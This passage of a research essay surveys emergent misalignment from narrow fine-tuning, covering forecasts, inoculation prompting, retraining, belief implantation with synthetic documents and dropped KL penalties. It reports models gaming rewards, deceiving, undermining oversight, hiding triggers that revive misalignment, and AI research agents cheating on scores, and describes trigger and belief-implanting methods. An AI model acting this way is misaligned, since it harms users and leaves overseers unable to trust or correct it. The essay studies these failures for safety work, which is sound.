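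Researchers also disagree about how well "persona" describes the result. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the general theory, in which post-training selects one of the characters learned in pretraining, doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to play distinct characters. They had models answer questionnaires in various roles, and the models fine-tuned on harmful data seemed to portray the roles more crudely.

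### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the persona account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, which weakens as prompts become less like the training data. To test this, they took 822 prompts from real users that a model could plausibly answer harmfully. Before fine-tuning the model, they compared the internal activity that each prompt produced in it with the activity that the fine-tuning data produced, and used one minus the cosine similarity as the distance between them. They then fine-tuned the model and had GPT-5.4 score its answers for evil from 0 to 100.

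They did this for 12 combinations of model and dataset, and in every one, answers were more evil for prompts closer to the training data. The average rank correlation was $-0.73$, where $-1$ would mean the score fell with every increase in distance, compared with only $-0.07$ for the same models before fine-tuning. The researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer of each model that gave the best result, so distance would probably predict a single answer less well. For the three datasets of bad advice, but not for insecure code, the closest prompts also tended to be the most open-ended, which may simply leave more room for a bad answer.

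The format of the questions and the training data also affects how often a model gives misaligned answers. Betley and colleagues found that their insecure-code model gave misaligned answers more often when it answered ordinary questions in the form of Python code. Dubiński and colleagues report that the rate for GPT-4o rose from 20% to 65%. Li and colleagues instead rewrote the training data, turning advice into code and code into advice while keeping the content, and this reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. An explanation based only on what the answers reveal about the assistant's character wouldn't predict such a large effect of format.

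Li and colleagues also challenge the idea that all misaligned models share an internal direction, a pattern of activity that researchers can remove to make any of them behave better. In one model, Olmo, fine-tuning on bad medical advice and on bad financial advice produced very similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.77. The directions from bad medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of $-0.04$. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from it raised the rate to 15.3%. A direction found in one misaligned model therefore doesn't always transfer to another, even when both started as the same model, though it may if their training data had a similar format.

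Researchers tested the persona account directly by comparing models fine-tuned on insecure code with the original models playing an evil character. They either told the original models to be evil or showed them eight examples of evil answers. The table gives the correlation between a prompt's distance from the insecure-code data and how evil the answer was.

| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Told to be evil | Shown evil answers |
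|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | +0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | +0.69 | +0.72 |

Only fine-tuning gave a strong negative correlation in every model, which the researchers take as evidence that fine-tuning doesn't simply install an evil persona. But results for the other two methods varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. In Olmo, an instruction to be evil produced the same pattern as fine-tuning.

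The comparison is evidence against a character that takes over everywhere equally, but it doesn't rule out one that appears mainly in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn such "conditional personas", which would also fade with distance. Li and colleagues predict where the bad answers will occur, while Wang and colleagues can produce and suppress them by changing particular features, so most of the evidence for each explanation is compatible with the other. Distance is not a complete explanation either, because adding a few random words to a question changed how evil the answers were, sometimes greatly, and distance hardly predicted these changes.

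### Learning to cheat

Researchers designed most of these datasets to contain bad answers, but a flawed reward can teach bad behaviour without anyone intending it. In November 2025, Anthropic reported on a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during the kind of reinforcement learning the company uses for its own products. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the model became misaligned well beyond those tasks. Further safety training removed the misbehaviour from tests that resembled ordinary chats, but up to 70% of it remained on tests where the model acted as an agent.

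When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the wider misalignment was 75% to 90% lower. As with insecure code requested for teaching, the model did much the same thing, but the act no longer suggested bad intentions. Anthropic's researchers suggest that a model learns during pretraining to associate cheating with other misconduct, and that permission breaks the link. However, they tested the model without those instructions, so it may still misbehave when a prompt contains similar wording.

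Wang and colleagues found a milder effect when they trained a model to cheat on real coding problems. The model became more deceptive and more willing to undermine oversight, but it scored zero for misalignment on their main test, though the toxic persona feature was more active than before. The difference between the two studies could come from the models, the training or the tests. Even harmless fine-tuning data can weaken a model's safeguards.

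### Does full control prevent misgeneralisation?

Johnston claimed that goals don't misgeneralise when the model fully controls the feature it is tuned to produce. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code looks like a clear test of this, because whether a program has a vulnerability depends on its text, not on a reader's reaction. The model learned to write such programs reliably, but its answers to questions about boredom and marriage also changed.

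Betley and colleagues consider emergent misalignment distinct from goal misgeneralisation because the bad behaviour is diffuse and serves no particular goal. It therefore isn't a counterexample by the strict definition. But Johnston used the term more loosely, for an AI that misunderstands the control its designer is trying to apply, and a model that learns hostility from a coding exercise fits that description.

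He could also reply that chat models violate his assumptions, since post-training leaves them poor at sampling from their own predictions. A further experiment weakens that reply. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen base model on the insecure code, and it gave misaligned answers more often than the chat version did. The test was limited, though. The tuned base model responded to every question with code, so the researchers had to embed their questions in a programming task, which kept the prompts close to the training data.

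One way to save the claim is to restrict it to the prompts used in training. Let $d(c)$ be the share of training prompts that are $c$. With a KL penalty, the objective is

$$J(q)=\sum_c d(c)\left[\sum_x q(x\mid c)\,r(c,x)-\beta\,D_{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid c),\,p(\cdot\mid c)\big)\right].$$

Each prompt has its own term in $J$, and the best response to it is the tilted distribution for that prompt. If a prompt never occurs in training, $d(c)=0$ and its term disappears, so the model could answer it in any way without changing $J$. The same is true of supervised fine-tuning, where the training error depends only on the examples. Johnston's result describes the ideal model on coding requests but doesn't constrain its answers about marriage. A real network uses the same parameters for both, so training it on coding also changes its answers about marriage, in a direction that the objective doesn't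 determine.

On this reading the claim is correct but offers little protection, because a designer cares about all the prompts that users will send. His examples don't show this problem, since his model only writes books and never has to respond to different requests.

On the other reading, the model did generalise as a good forecaster would. Suppose that a model trained on human writing treats each answer as the work of an author who is either helpful or malicious, and at first gives a 1% chance to malicious. A helpful author leaves a serious vulnerability in 5% of programs, and a malicious one in 90%, so each vulnerable program multiplies the odds of malice by $0.90/0.05=18$. The probability of a malicious author rises to 15% after one example, 77% after two and 98% after three. If the user had asked for the vulnerability, both authors would have supplied it, and the probability would have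 stayed at 1%. This matches the difference between the original experiment and the version with legitimate requests. On this reading, the theory still holds, and the designer's mistake was failing to ask what else a malicious author would write.

Most insecure code is presumably written by careless programmers who wish nobody harm. If we add a careless author to the example, with an initial probability of 10% and the same 90% rate of vulnerabilities as the malicious author, the careless author remains ten times as likely as the malicious one however many examples the model is trained on. The probability of malice never rises much above 9%. But if the malicious author's rate is 95% instead, a hundred examples raise the probability of malice to about 96%. Whether the designer should have expected malice therefore depends on a small difference in rates that no designer could estimate reliably.

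The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* states that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had predicted this kind of behaviour. Its best current explanation is that the model infers malicious intent behind the training examples. It notes that this would be a sophisticated inference for a weak model, which fits the stronger effect in more capable ones. The explanation does not account as well for the influence of format or for the villain stories that failed to cause misalignment. It also seems to predict misalignment in nearly all answers or nearly none, rather than the 20% seen in GPT-4o, though a malicious author need not sound malicious in every answer.

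The two readings can both be partly right, since the objective doesn't determine the model's other answers and the model's expectations about authors may help to determine them. But if the second reading is right, the designer must do much more than Johnston asked of her. Knowing how often a feature appears in the training data is no longer enough, because she must also guess which hidden cause the model will infer from her examples.

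Researchers could test how much of the effect the second reading explains by giving an untuned base model the insecure programs in a prompt, followed by an unrelated question. The model would then condition on the examples without any change to its parameters, which is the forecast Johnston recommends. Vetter and colleagues cite research in which narrow bad examples in a prompt caused broad misalignment, so inference from examples can produce at least some of the effect. If the fine-tuned model gave many more hostile answers than the prompted one, or gave them to different questions, the difference would have to come from the training itself.

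## Can designers foresee and correct the changes?

Before fine-tuning, a designer can forecast the effects with little compute by putting some of her training examples in a prompt and seeing how the untuned model then answers other questions. Johnston recommends a similar forecast. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with several others.

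They chose 24 traits, including cooperation, sycophancy and power-seeking. For each trait, they fine-tuned a model on 50 answers that displayed it, then measured how much the other 23 had changed. They used a small Qwen chat model, its base model and a much larger model from Nvidia. The table gives the rank correlation between each forecast and the measured side effects.

| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation |
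|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| Eight examples in a prompt, base model | 0.67 |
| An instruction to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Average effect of training on the other traits | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's forecast | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral data | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's forecast of its own changes | 0.24 |
| Eight examples in a prompt, chat model | 0.16 |

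Examples in a prompt predicted the base model's side effects almost as well as any other method, but they were nearly useless for the chat model. Johnston's argument would lead us to expect this, since post-training damages a model's ability to sample from its own predictions. With only one model of each type, though, the difference could be specific to Qwen.

The best forecasts came from trying the fine-tuning on other models. A designer who ran no experiments would have had only Claude's forecast, the model's own forecast and the human correlations, and none of these did better than 0.35. Claude had read the test questions and scoring rules but hadn't seen any results. At its best, it was right 64% of the time about whether a trait would rise, fall or stay the same.

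Many of the changes had little to do with the trait in the training data. Whatever the researchers trained it on, the Qwen chat model tended to drift back towards its base model, and it refused fewer harmful requests and showed less care for the user. A designer who knows the base model can therefore anticipate some of the damage. Other effects would be hard to guess. Training for cooperation increased compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 standard deviations on the researchers' scale, and training a model to claim sentience increased its tendency towards self-preservation by 1.10. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination only once. Their training answers also inevitably displayed more than one trait, so some of these side effects may come from the data.

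Researchers' forecasts also fail fairly often. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), a study of how later fine-tuning affects models trained on repeated solutions, researchers registered numerical predictions before each experiment. The predictions behind their main claims held, but 7 of the 17 registered for a later round of experiments failed.

### Looking inside the model first

A designer may also want to know which questions will bring out bad answers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to predict this from the activity each question produced inside the model before the narrow fine-tuning. They measured that activity along 150 random directions and used regression to predict the harmlessness scores of the fine-tuned model's answers from those measurements. On questions left out of the fit, the regression explained between 22% and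 52% of the variation in scores. Its typical error was 16 to 21 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 24 to 27 for always guessing the average.

The researchers needed scores from the fine-tuned model to fit the regression, so a designer couldn't use it to forecast the changes before training. After training, she could save some testing by scoring a few hundred questions and using the regression to find others that deserve attention. The pattern of bad answers differed between training datasets, though.

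Screening the training data would give an earlier warning, but reading it may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on real answers to chemistry questions from Stack Overflow's network of sites. The lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment, but the highest-rated ones also caused some. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reports emergent misalignment from training on answers that only expressed odd tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. A reviewer looking for harmful content would have passed both datasets.

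Designers can also screen data with persona vectors. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait. Researchers can find it by comparing the activity when the model shows the trait with the activity when it doesn't. A designer could measure how much further her training answers lie along the vector for malice than the answers the model would have given on its own. A large gap would suggest that training will push the model towards malice, even if no single answer looks malicious.

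The vectors exist early enough to be used for screening. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that they were present within the first 0.22% of pretraining in OLMo-3, an open model, and that these early vectors could still steer the finished chat model. But a designer can only screen for traits she has thought of. Li and colleagues also found that bad medical advice and insecure code moved one model in nearly unrelated directions, which suggests that a single vector for malice could miss some dangerous data.

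Similar measurements can help once training has begun. Wang and colleagues found that their toxic persona feature sometimes became more active before misaligned answers appeared in their ordinary tests. A designer who monitored it could stop training early, although she would already have paid for part of it.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts but not the answers. Tan and colleagues wanted to teach a model to write in capital letters, using examples whose answers were all in capitals and in Spanish. They added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every example during training and removed it afterwards. The tuned model then answered in English, often in capitals.

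Their explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training has less reason to change the model. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the model answers in Spanish with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$, where training can adjust $z$. Each Spanish example pushes $z$ up in proportion to

$$\frac{d\ln p}{dz}=1-p.$$

If the model would answer in Spanish only 1% of the time, the push toward Spanish is 0.99. If the instruction raises that to 95%, the push falls to 0.05, about a twentieth as strong. The instruction doesn't change the probability of capital letters, so the model still learns to use them.

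For emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". It almost completely prevented broad misalignment from three datasets, including insecure code and the odd tastes, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. An instruction that described the code's hidden errors also worked, but a very similar one that left them out did not. Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also weakened another skill, its use of capitals, but this didn't happen in a Qwen model.

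With inoculation, however, every training prompt contains the instruction, so the training objective doesn't constrain the model's answers to prompts without it. The designer is relying on the model to learn that the instruction is the reason for the bad answers, and so to answer normally when it is absent.

Dubiński and colleagues tested this with a dataset that mixes 90 questions and answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions share an unusual formatting instruction. After training on this data without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when asked in that format. The researchers then trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When they left out this roleplay instruction at test time, seven of the ten gave the name Hitler at most 1% of the time. When they restored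 it, the rate was close to 100% in the nine models where inoculation had worked. Some of these models also called themselves Hitler when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

A designer would struggle to guess such triggers from their meaning. After GPT-4.1 was inoculated against insecure code, telling it that it was "a maximally truth-seeking AI" was enough to bring out misaligned answers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts brought back more of the suppressed behaviour when they produced internal activity in the model closer to that produced by the training prompts. This similarity predicted a trigger's strength better than comparing the texts did, so a designer could use it to choose which prompts to test.

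Moving inoculation to an earlier stage of training doesn't remove the triggers. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) marked the unsafe setting with an invented word. Every cue containing the word increased misalignment, and prompts that negated the instruction often did too.

Two changes to the training data did help. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction asking for them. When they restored the instruction, 21.6% of GPT-4.1's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if Qwen had written the wrong answers, compared with 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning behind the wrong answers reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%, though some of the drop was due to the format of the data. In Anthropic's reinforcement learning, the model writes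 its own training data and the data includes its reasoning, which may be part of why inoculation reduced misalignment so much there.

### Mixing in good data, or adding a penalty

Developers can also dilute bad examples with good ones. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when they changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

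They found the same pattern when they mixed insecure code with helpful answers to ordinary requests. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. That rate rose to 25.0% when they told it to format its answers as a Python string. With only 20% insecure code, the rate for Python-formatted answers was still 22.3%. The model seems to have learned from the good examples where to behave well. If a model treats its training data as the work of several authors, adding helpful answers gives it reason to associate the malicious author mainly with code, but no reason to discard that author.

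Mixing good examples into the training data does little harm to performance. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compares this method with inoculation, KL penalties and steering with persona vectors. On harmless fine-tuning data, good examples and inoculation did not impair the model's ability to learn, but a KL penalty stopped it from learning three tiers of the task. During reinforcement learning, the model scored 87.7 with a KL penalty, 91.3 when 5% of the data were good examples, and 93.7 when 20% were. Adding an "evil" persona vector during this training, which is meant to keep the model from becoming evil, stopped its accuracy from improving or even lowered it. On another task, however, none of the defences did much harm, and the KL penalty slightly improved the score.

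It makes sense that the penalty hinders some lessons more than others, because it discourages every change in the model's answers to the training prompts, wanted or not. If the lesson is something the original model would almost never write, the penalty works directly against it. A designer could instead measure the divergence on unrelated prompts, where she wants no change. But she would have to choose those prompts, and the fishing trip shows how easily she could leave out one that matters.

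Changing the pace of training seems to help less. Zhang and colleagues varied the learning schedule while fine-tuning a Qwen model on risky financial advice, to find a run that learned the advice equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. On their larger sets of questions, the biggest advantage in alignment was between one and five points out of 100, which could easily be noise.

### Does retraining remove the misalignment?

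Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment of a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code, although thousands of examples had produced it. The harmless examples did not have to concern good conduct. The original assistant's character may have been largely intact, so that a little training was enough to restore it. If so, the misaligned character may also have survived the repair.

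Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. Misaligned answers to standard questions almost disappeared. With the Python formatting instruction, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it, and most of these came from two of the eight questions. Retraining therefore left some misalignment, but far less than mixing insecure code with other data, which gave a rate of at least 22.3% in the same test when a fifth or more of the data was insecure code. Anthropic's safety training was less successful, since much of its model's misbehaviour remained when the model acted as an agent.

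A clean test result is weak evidence that the misalignment is gone. If a designer collects 100 answers to each of eight questions and none is misaligned, the true rate on those questions could still be as high as 0.37%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a million conversations would include about 3,700 misaligned answers. She also learns nothing about how the model responds to cues she didn't test.

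If the designer knows the trigger, she can train against it. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes restoring the inoculation instruction to an inoculated model and training the model to answer as it would without the instruction. This targets the known trigger, but its effect on unknown triggers depends on how the model generalises. Later fine-tuning might also undo a repair. Hunter and colleagues found that fine-tuning on even neutral data made Qwen slightly less likely to refuse harmful requests, and they recommend repeating safety tests after any fine-tuning.

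### Finding repairs by trial and error

A designer who can't predict which repair will work can try many and keep the best. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this job to AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents tried to fix ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests, in open models with roughly two to seven billion parameters. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, saw how each method scored on three to five benchmarks and built on one another's results.

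The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap between the untreated model's score and a perfect score it closed. In two runs on sycophancy, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap. They rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had not seen. The selected methods also worked on larger models, and usually reduced the failure when another AI probed the model over several turns. By contrast, improving the score on a single benchmark did not produce a repair that generalised.

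Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the agents, because the people submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts and so included some luck. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a better score.

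In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours repairing an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It used about 2,400 training examples to raise the model's alignment score to 65%. The version Anthropic released scored 72%.

These results make correction look much more achievable than prediction, at least for failures someone can already measure. They do not help with failures nobody has thought to test for. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They suggest training a model on the histories of earlier models to forecast which new failures are likely. Such a forecaster would have to do much better than Claude, which had only modest success at predicting side effects.

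### Teaching a model a fact

A designer may want to change what a model treats as true, for example so that it plans journeys on the basis that an airport has closed. One method is synthetic document fine-tuning, in which another model writes many documents, such as news stories and reference articles, set in a world where the fact is true. The designer then fine-tunes her model on these documents, hoping it will learn the fact as it learned others in pretraining.

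It is hard to tell whether the model then believes the fact. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, say that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps predict what it does. On that view, a tester should ask about the airport in many ways, check that the answers agree, and then set tasks in which the closure matters but nobody mentions it.

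Smith and colleagues report that in research from 2025, synthetic documents implanted some beliefs but not others, and worked less well for implausible ones. They found that plausibility also matters when the false information is in a prompt. Google's Gemini, when told that it was Qwen, kept up the identity even after they told it to stop roleplaying, but it almost always gave up the identity of a secret service agent guarding a facility under the White House.

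Models can also fail to draw simple conclusions from what they have learned. Hunter and colleagues cite research showing that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to learn that B is A. They also cite a 2026 study of models that fail to learn negations in their training data, so documents stating that the airport is not open might teach a model that it is open.

Tan and colleagues designed an experiment to study inoculation, but it also tests whether a model uses what it has learned. They first taught a Qwen model that it answers in Spanish when told it is Bob and in capitals when told it is Alice. They then trained it on answers in capitalised Spanish, using "You are Bob" or "You are Alice" as the inoculation. "You are Bob" worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish, so the model had evidently connected the name with the language. "You are Alice" worked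 much less well, even though they had taught both associations in the same way.

Smith and colleagues' more basic objection is that supervised fine-tuning changes what a model does without necessarily changing what it believes. A model that learns to say the airport is closed may believe it, or may have learned only that this is the expected answer. Both possibilities fit the training answers equally well, so more answers of the same type can't distinguish them. Synthetic documents are an improvement because they can describe consequences, such as diverted flights and empty car parks. But a model could still learn to treat the airport as closed only in documents like these, much as the recipe model learned to misbehave mainly around fish.

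The difference between reciting a fact and relying on it matters to a designer only when the two would lead to different behaviour. Such cases are hard to find in plain conversation, because the model only talks. Smith and colleagues expect agents to provide clearer evidence, because an agent's actions can contradict its words. For example, an agent that says the airport is closed and then books a flight from it has not learned what the designer wanted to teach.

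## Do developers have reason to keep fine-tuned models predictable?

A fine-tuned model that stays close to its base model is easier to predict, but few developers would accept a worse product to make it more predictable. In *When can a mimic surprise you?*, Johnston described three things that might happen if developers weakened the KL penalty to get better results.

A model fine-tuned far from its base model might stop working. If it relies on what it learned in pretraining to handle new situations, the fine-tuning could ruin its abilities before it did anything dangerous. Johnston calls such a model "passively safe". The model might instead stay capable enough to be dangerous, but start giving results nobody wants long before it did anything dangerous. Safety would then be "incentive compatible", because a developer who cared only about the product would stay near the base model anyway.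 Finally, moving far from the base model might improve performance. Safety would then be "incentive incompatible", because a developer would have to give up some of that performance to get it.

Johnston's evidence in 2022 came from small models. Training GPT-2 on reward alone made far more of the functions it wrote compile, and Paulus, Xiong and Socher had similarly raised the scores of a model that summarised text. Both models got better at what their training rewarded, which counts against passive safety. But the functions were trivially short, and the summaries could score higher without being more readable or relevant, so developers had a reason to keep a model closer to the original. Johnston called the evidence very weak on both points, since much more advanced systems might behave differently on harder problems. The evidence also could not reveal any danger, because a one-line function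 could hardly do much harm.

He also cited research in which pretraining on nonsense or synthetic text prepared models surprisingly well for later tasks. If that holds generally, a capable model doesn't have to closely resemble human writers, and behavior that is rare in people might not be rare in the model. He gave this possibility little weight because people could ask GPT-3 a question and get a sensible answer.

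Johnston's impression was that developers chose the strength of the penalty more often for performance than for safety. If so, they would keep the penalty only as long as it improved performance.

### Why developers dropped the penalty

In 2025, many developers began training models to reason at length about mathematics and code, with a program checking each final answer. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain why they left out the KL penalty. The penalty keeps a model near text that a learned reward model can judge accurately, but a program that compares an answer with the known solution stays accurate however far the model moves. Dropping it also saves the memory and computation of running a second copy of the model for comparison, and they thought it might improve results.

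*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives a different reason. A model that learns to reason at length can move far from where it started, so its developers saw no need for the penalty that restricts this movement. Their recipe brought a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters to 50% on AIME 2024, a set of American math competition problems, compared with 30% for the standard method. They reported the effects of five other changes one at a time, but not the effect of removing the penalty, so we can't tell how much its removal contributed.

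Other developers have also removed the penalty. *MiMo* (2025), Xiaomi's report on its reasoning model, reports that removing it improved performance without loss of stability. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the removal as common practice and reports no over-optimisation. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) was trained without the penalty because two graphics processors didn't have enough memory for both copies of the model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best strength varies between subjects, and that a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics.

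Hard problems make a strong penalty especially unattractive. If the base model succeeds with probability $A$, ideal training with a yes-or-no reward raises this to a probability $B$ that satisfies

$$\ln\frac{B}{1-B}=\ln\frac{A}{1-A}+\frac1\beta.$$

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a study of image generators, points out that the success rate can therefore grow by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, tuning it with $\beta=0.1$ would raise its success rate to only about 2%. To reach 90%, the designer would have to lower $\beta$ to about 0.06. When success is rarer, she has to weaken the penalty further and has fewer examples to base a forecast on.

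The arguments for dropping the penalty are about whether the reward stays accurate, not whether anyone can predict the model. Dymetman cites both papers and points out that the reward alone can't favour the filtered model over one that repeats a single correct answer. By Johnston's argument, results should be most predictable on tasks where the output alone determines the reward, but that argument depends on the penalty, which developers have dropped on those tasks.

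Rewarding the final answer also leaves much of the model's reasoning unspecified. *DAPO*'s main reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and its developers rewrote the problems so that every answer was a whole number. Many lines of reasoning can lead to the same number, and apart from a penalty for excessive length, nothing in the reward determined which one the model would use.

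### What they gained and lost

Reasoning models became much better at mathematics after moving far from their base models, so passive safety looks wrong, at least in its simple form. But some of their abilities eventually decline. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with the *DAPO* method. Its success on the training problems kept rising, while its AIME score rose to a peak and then fell. Both measured correct answers, so a flawed reward did not cause the fall. The model had apparently learned methods that worked mainly on problems like the training problems.

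The researchers went back to the best version and continued training, now with a penalty for moving away from that version. Penalties of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the decline. A penalty of 1 prevented it but also stopped the model from improving. (DeepSeek-R1, an influential reasoning model, used 0.001.)

Huang and colleagues had more success when they added a correct answer from the earlier version to each group of new attempts and adjusted the training objective to match. The AIME score rose from 37.1% to 43.0%, and a newer Qwen model improved from 37.0% to 48.1%. These gains give developers a reason to preserve a model's older ways of solving problems, but not to stay near the base model. When the researchers penalised distance from the base model instead, performance quickly deteriorated, and the new method worked best when they regularly replaced the earlier version with a more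 recent one. The original training data would therefore become less and less relevant to a designer's forecasts.

Models can also forget skills. In *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained three small Qwen models on mathematics and then on chat. They scored retention so that 100 means no loss of mathematical skill and 0 means as much loss as training without a KL penalty. The usual KL penalty scored 68 for the smallest model and 26 for the middle one, and for the largest it was worse than no penalty. A new, narrower penalty scored 72, 75 and 46. All three models also learned to chat slightly better with it than without any penalty, so preserving old behaviour doesn't always reduce performance on the new task.

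The new penalty is also promising for forecasting. Let $A_q$ be the share of the tuned model's outputs that pass the test, $q_+$ the distribution of those passing outputs, and $p_*$ the filtered model. The objective is

$$J(q)=A_q-\beta\,D_{KL}(p_*,q_+).$$

The first term rewards outputs that pass, and the second penalizes the model only for changing the proportions among them. The filtered model is best on both terms for any value of $\beta$, whereas an ordinary penalty leads to that model only as $\beta$ approaches zero. In the experiment, however, the researchers applied the penalty to mathematics problems while the model learned to chat, and a penalty used this way protects only the skills a designer thinks to include.

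This approach also relies on full control. In the example with three kinds of book, every kind persuades someone. When the designer compares the persuasive books from the two models, the proportions of the three kinds match only if the tuned model writes exactly as the base model did. Any change that persuades more readers therefore incurs the penalty, so reward and predictability conflict again.

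An ordinary penalty on how much a model changes helps developers less than its popularity might suggest, even when the reward is unreliable. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained a Llama model to score well with an AI judge and tried four penalty strengths between 0.001 and 0.1. According to a stronger judge, the model exploited the first judge's errors in much the same way each time. One explanation, from *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), is that the penalty limits how much a model changes but not in which direction. A small penalty did help somewhat in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), where the reward was the model's own certainty, by slowing the collapse of the model's answers.

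So far, this looks most like Johnston's case in which distance is beneficial. But that case also requires that distance make the models less safe, and most of these experiments measured only how well the models did their tasks. Anthropic's model that learned to cheat on coding tasks and then misbehaved elsewhere is better evidence that distance reduces safety. But the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared when the training instructions permitted cheating, so distance alone did not make the model less safe.

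### Refusing to release a model

A developer can also train a model freely and then decide not to release it. This is expensive because the developer has already paid for the training. But customers have good reason to avoid a deceptive assistant, so withholding one could serve both safety and the developer's commercial interest.

Customers have good reason to avoid a deceptive assistant, so the decision fits Johnston's hope that safety and commercial interest coincide. It was still expensive, because OpenAI had already trained the model. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. Such a safeguard also works only for faults the tests can detect, and OpenAI had released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o when none of its release tests measured sycophancy.

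A failed test also doesn't show whether the model surprised anyone, unless the developer wrote down a forecast beforehand. A model that cheats half the time may be behaving as its developer expected, even though the developer wanted something else.

### When someone else does the fine-tuning

So far the designer has mostly been the company that built the model. But many companies let customers fine-tune their models, and anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public. Whoever does so becomes the designer, usually without having seen the original training data. The original developer knows that data but may not know what the new designer is teaching the model or why, so neither has everything needed to predict well how the fine-tuned model will behave.

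The original safety tests may not help much either, because alignment produced by retraining is not robust to small changes in a model's weights (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026, *Controllable AI*). The new designer may also have little reason to look for problems outside the intended task. For example, a company that tunes a model to write code will notice bad code, but it might never ask the model for advice about marriage. A company that hosts a model can test the customer's version and withdraw it, but a developer can't take back weights it has published.

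In the European Union, the main test of when responsibility shifts is how much computation the new training uses. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the new designer can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations if the original model is classed as posing systemic risk, and a third of $10^{23}$ otherwise. For models without systemic risk, the new provider's duties cover only the modification, such as documenting the changes and the new training data.

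Fine-tuning on a small dataset can change a model's behaviour while using far less computation than this threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model on 18 trillion tokens, and a customer then fine-tunes it on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each, the same number of examples that made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. The customer has used about one six-millionth of the original computation, and would need two million times as much to reach the threshold. Other laws may still apply to what the customer does with the model, but under this test the customer does not become its provider. The amount of training is easy to verify, but it is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour has changed.

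### Choosing what to reward

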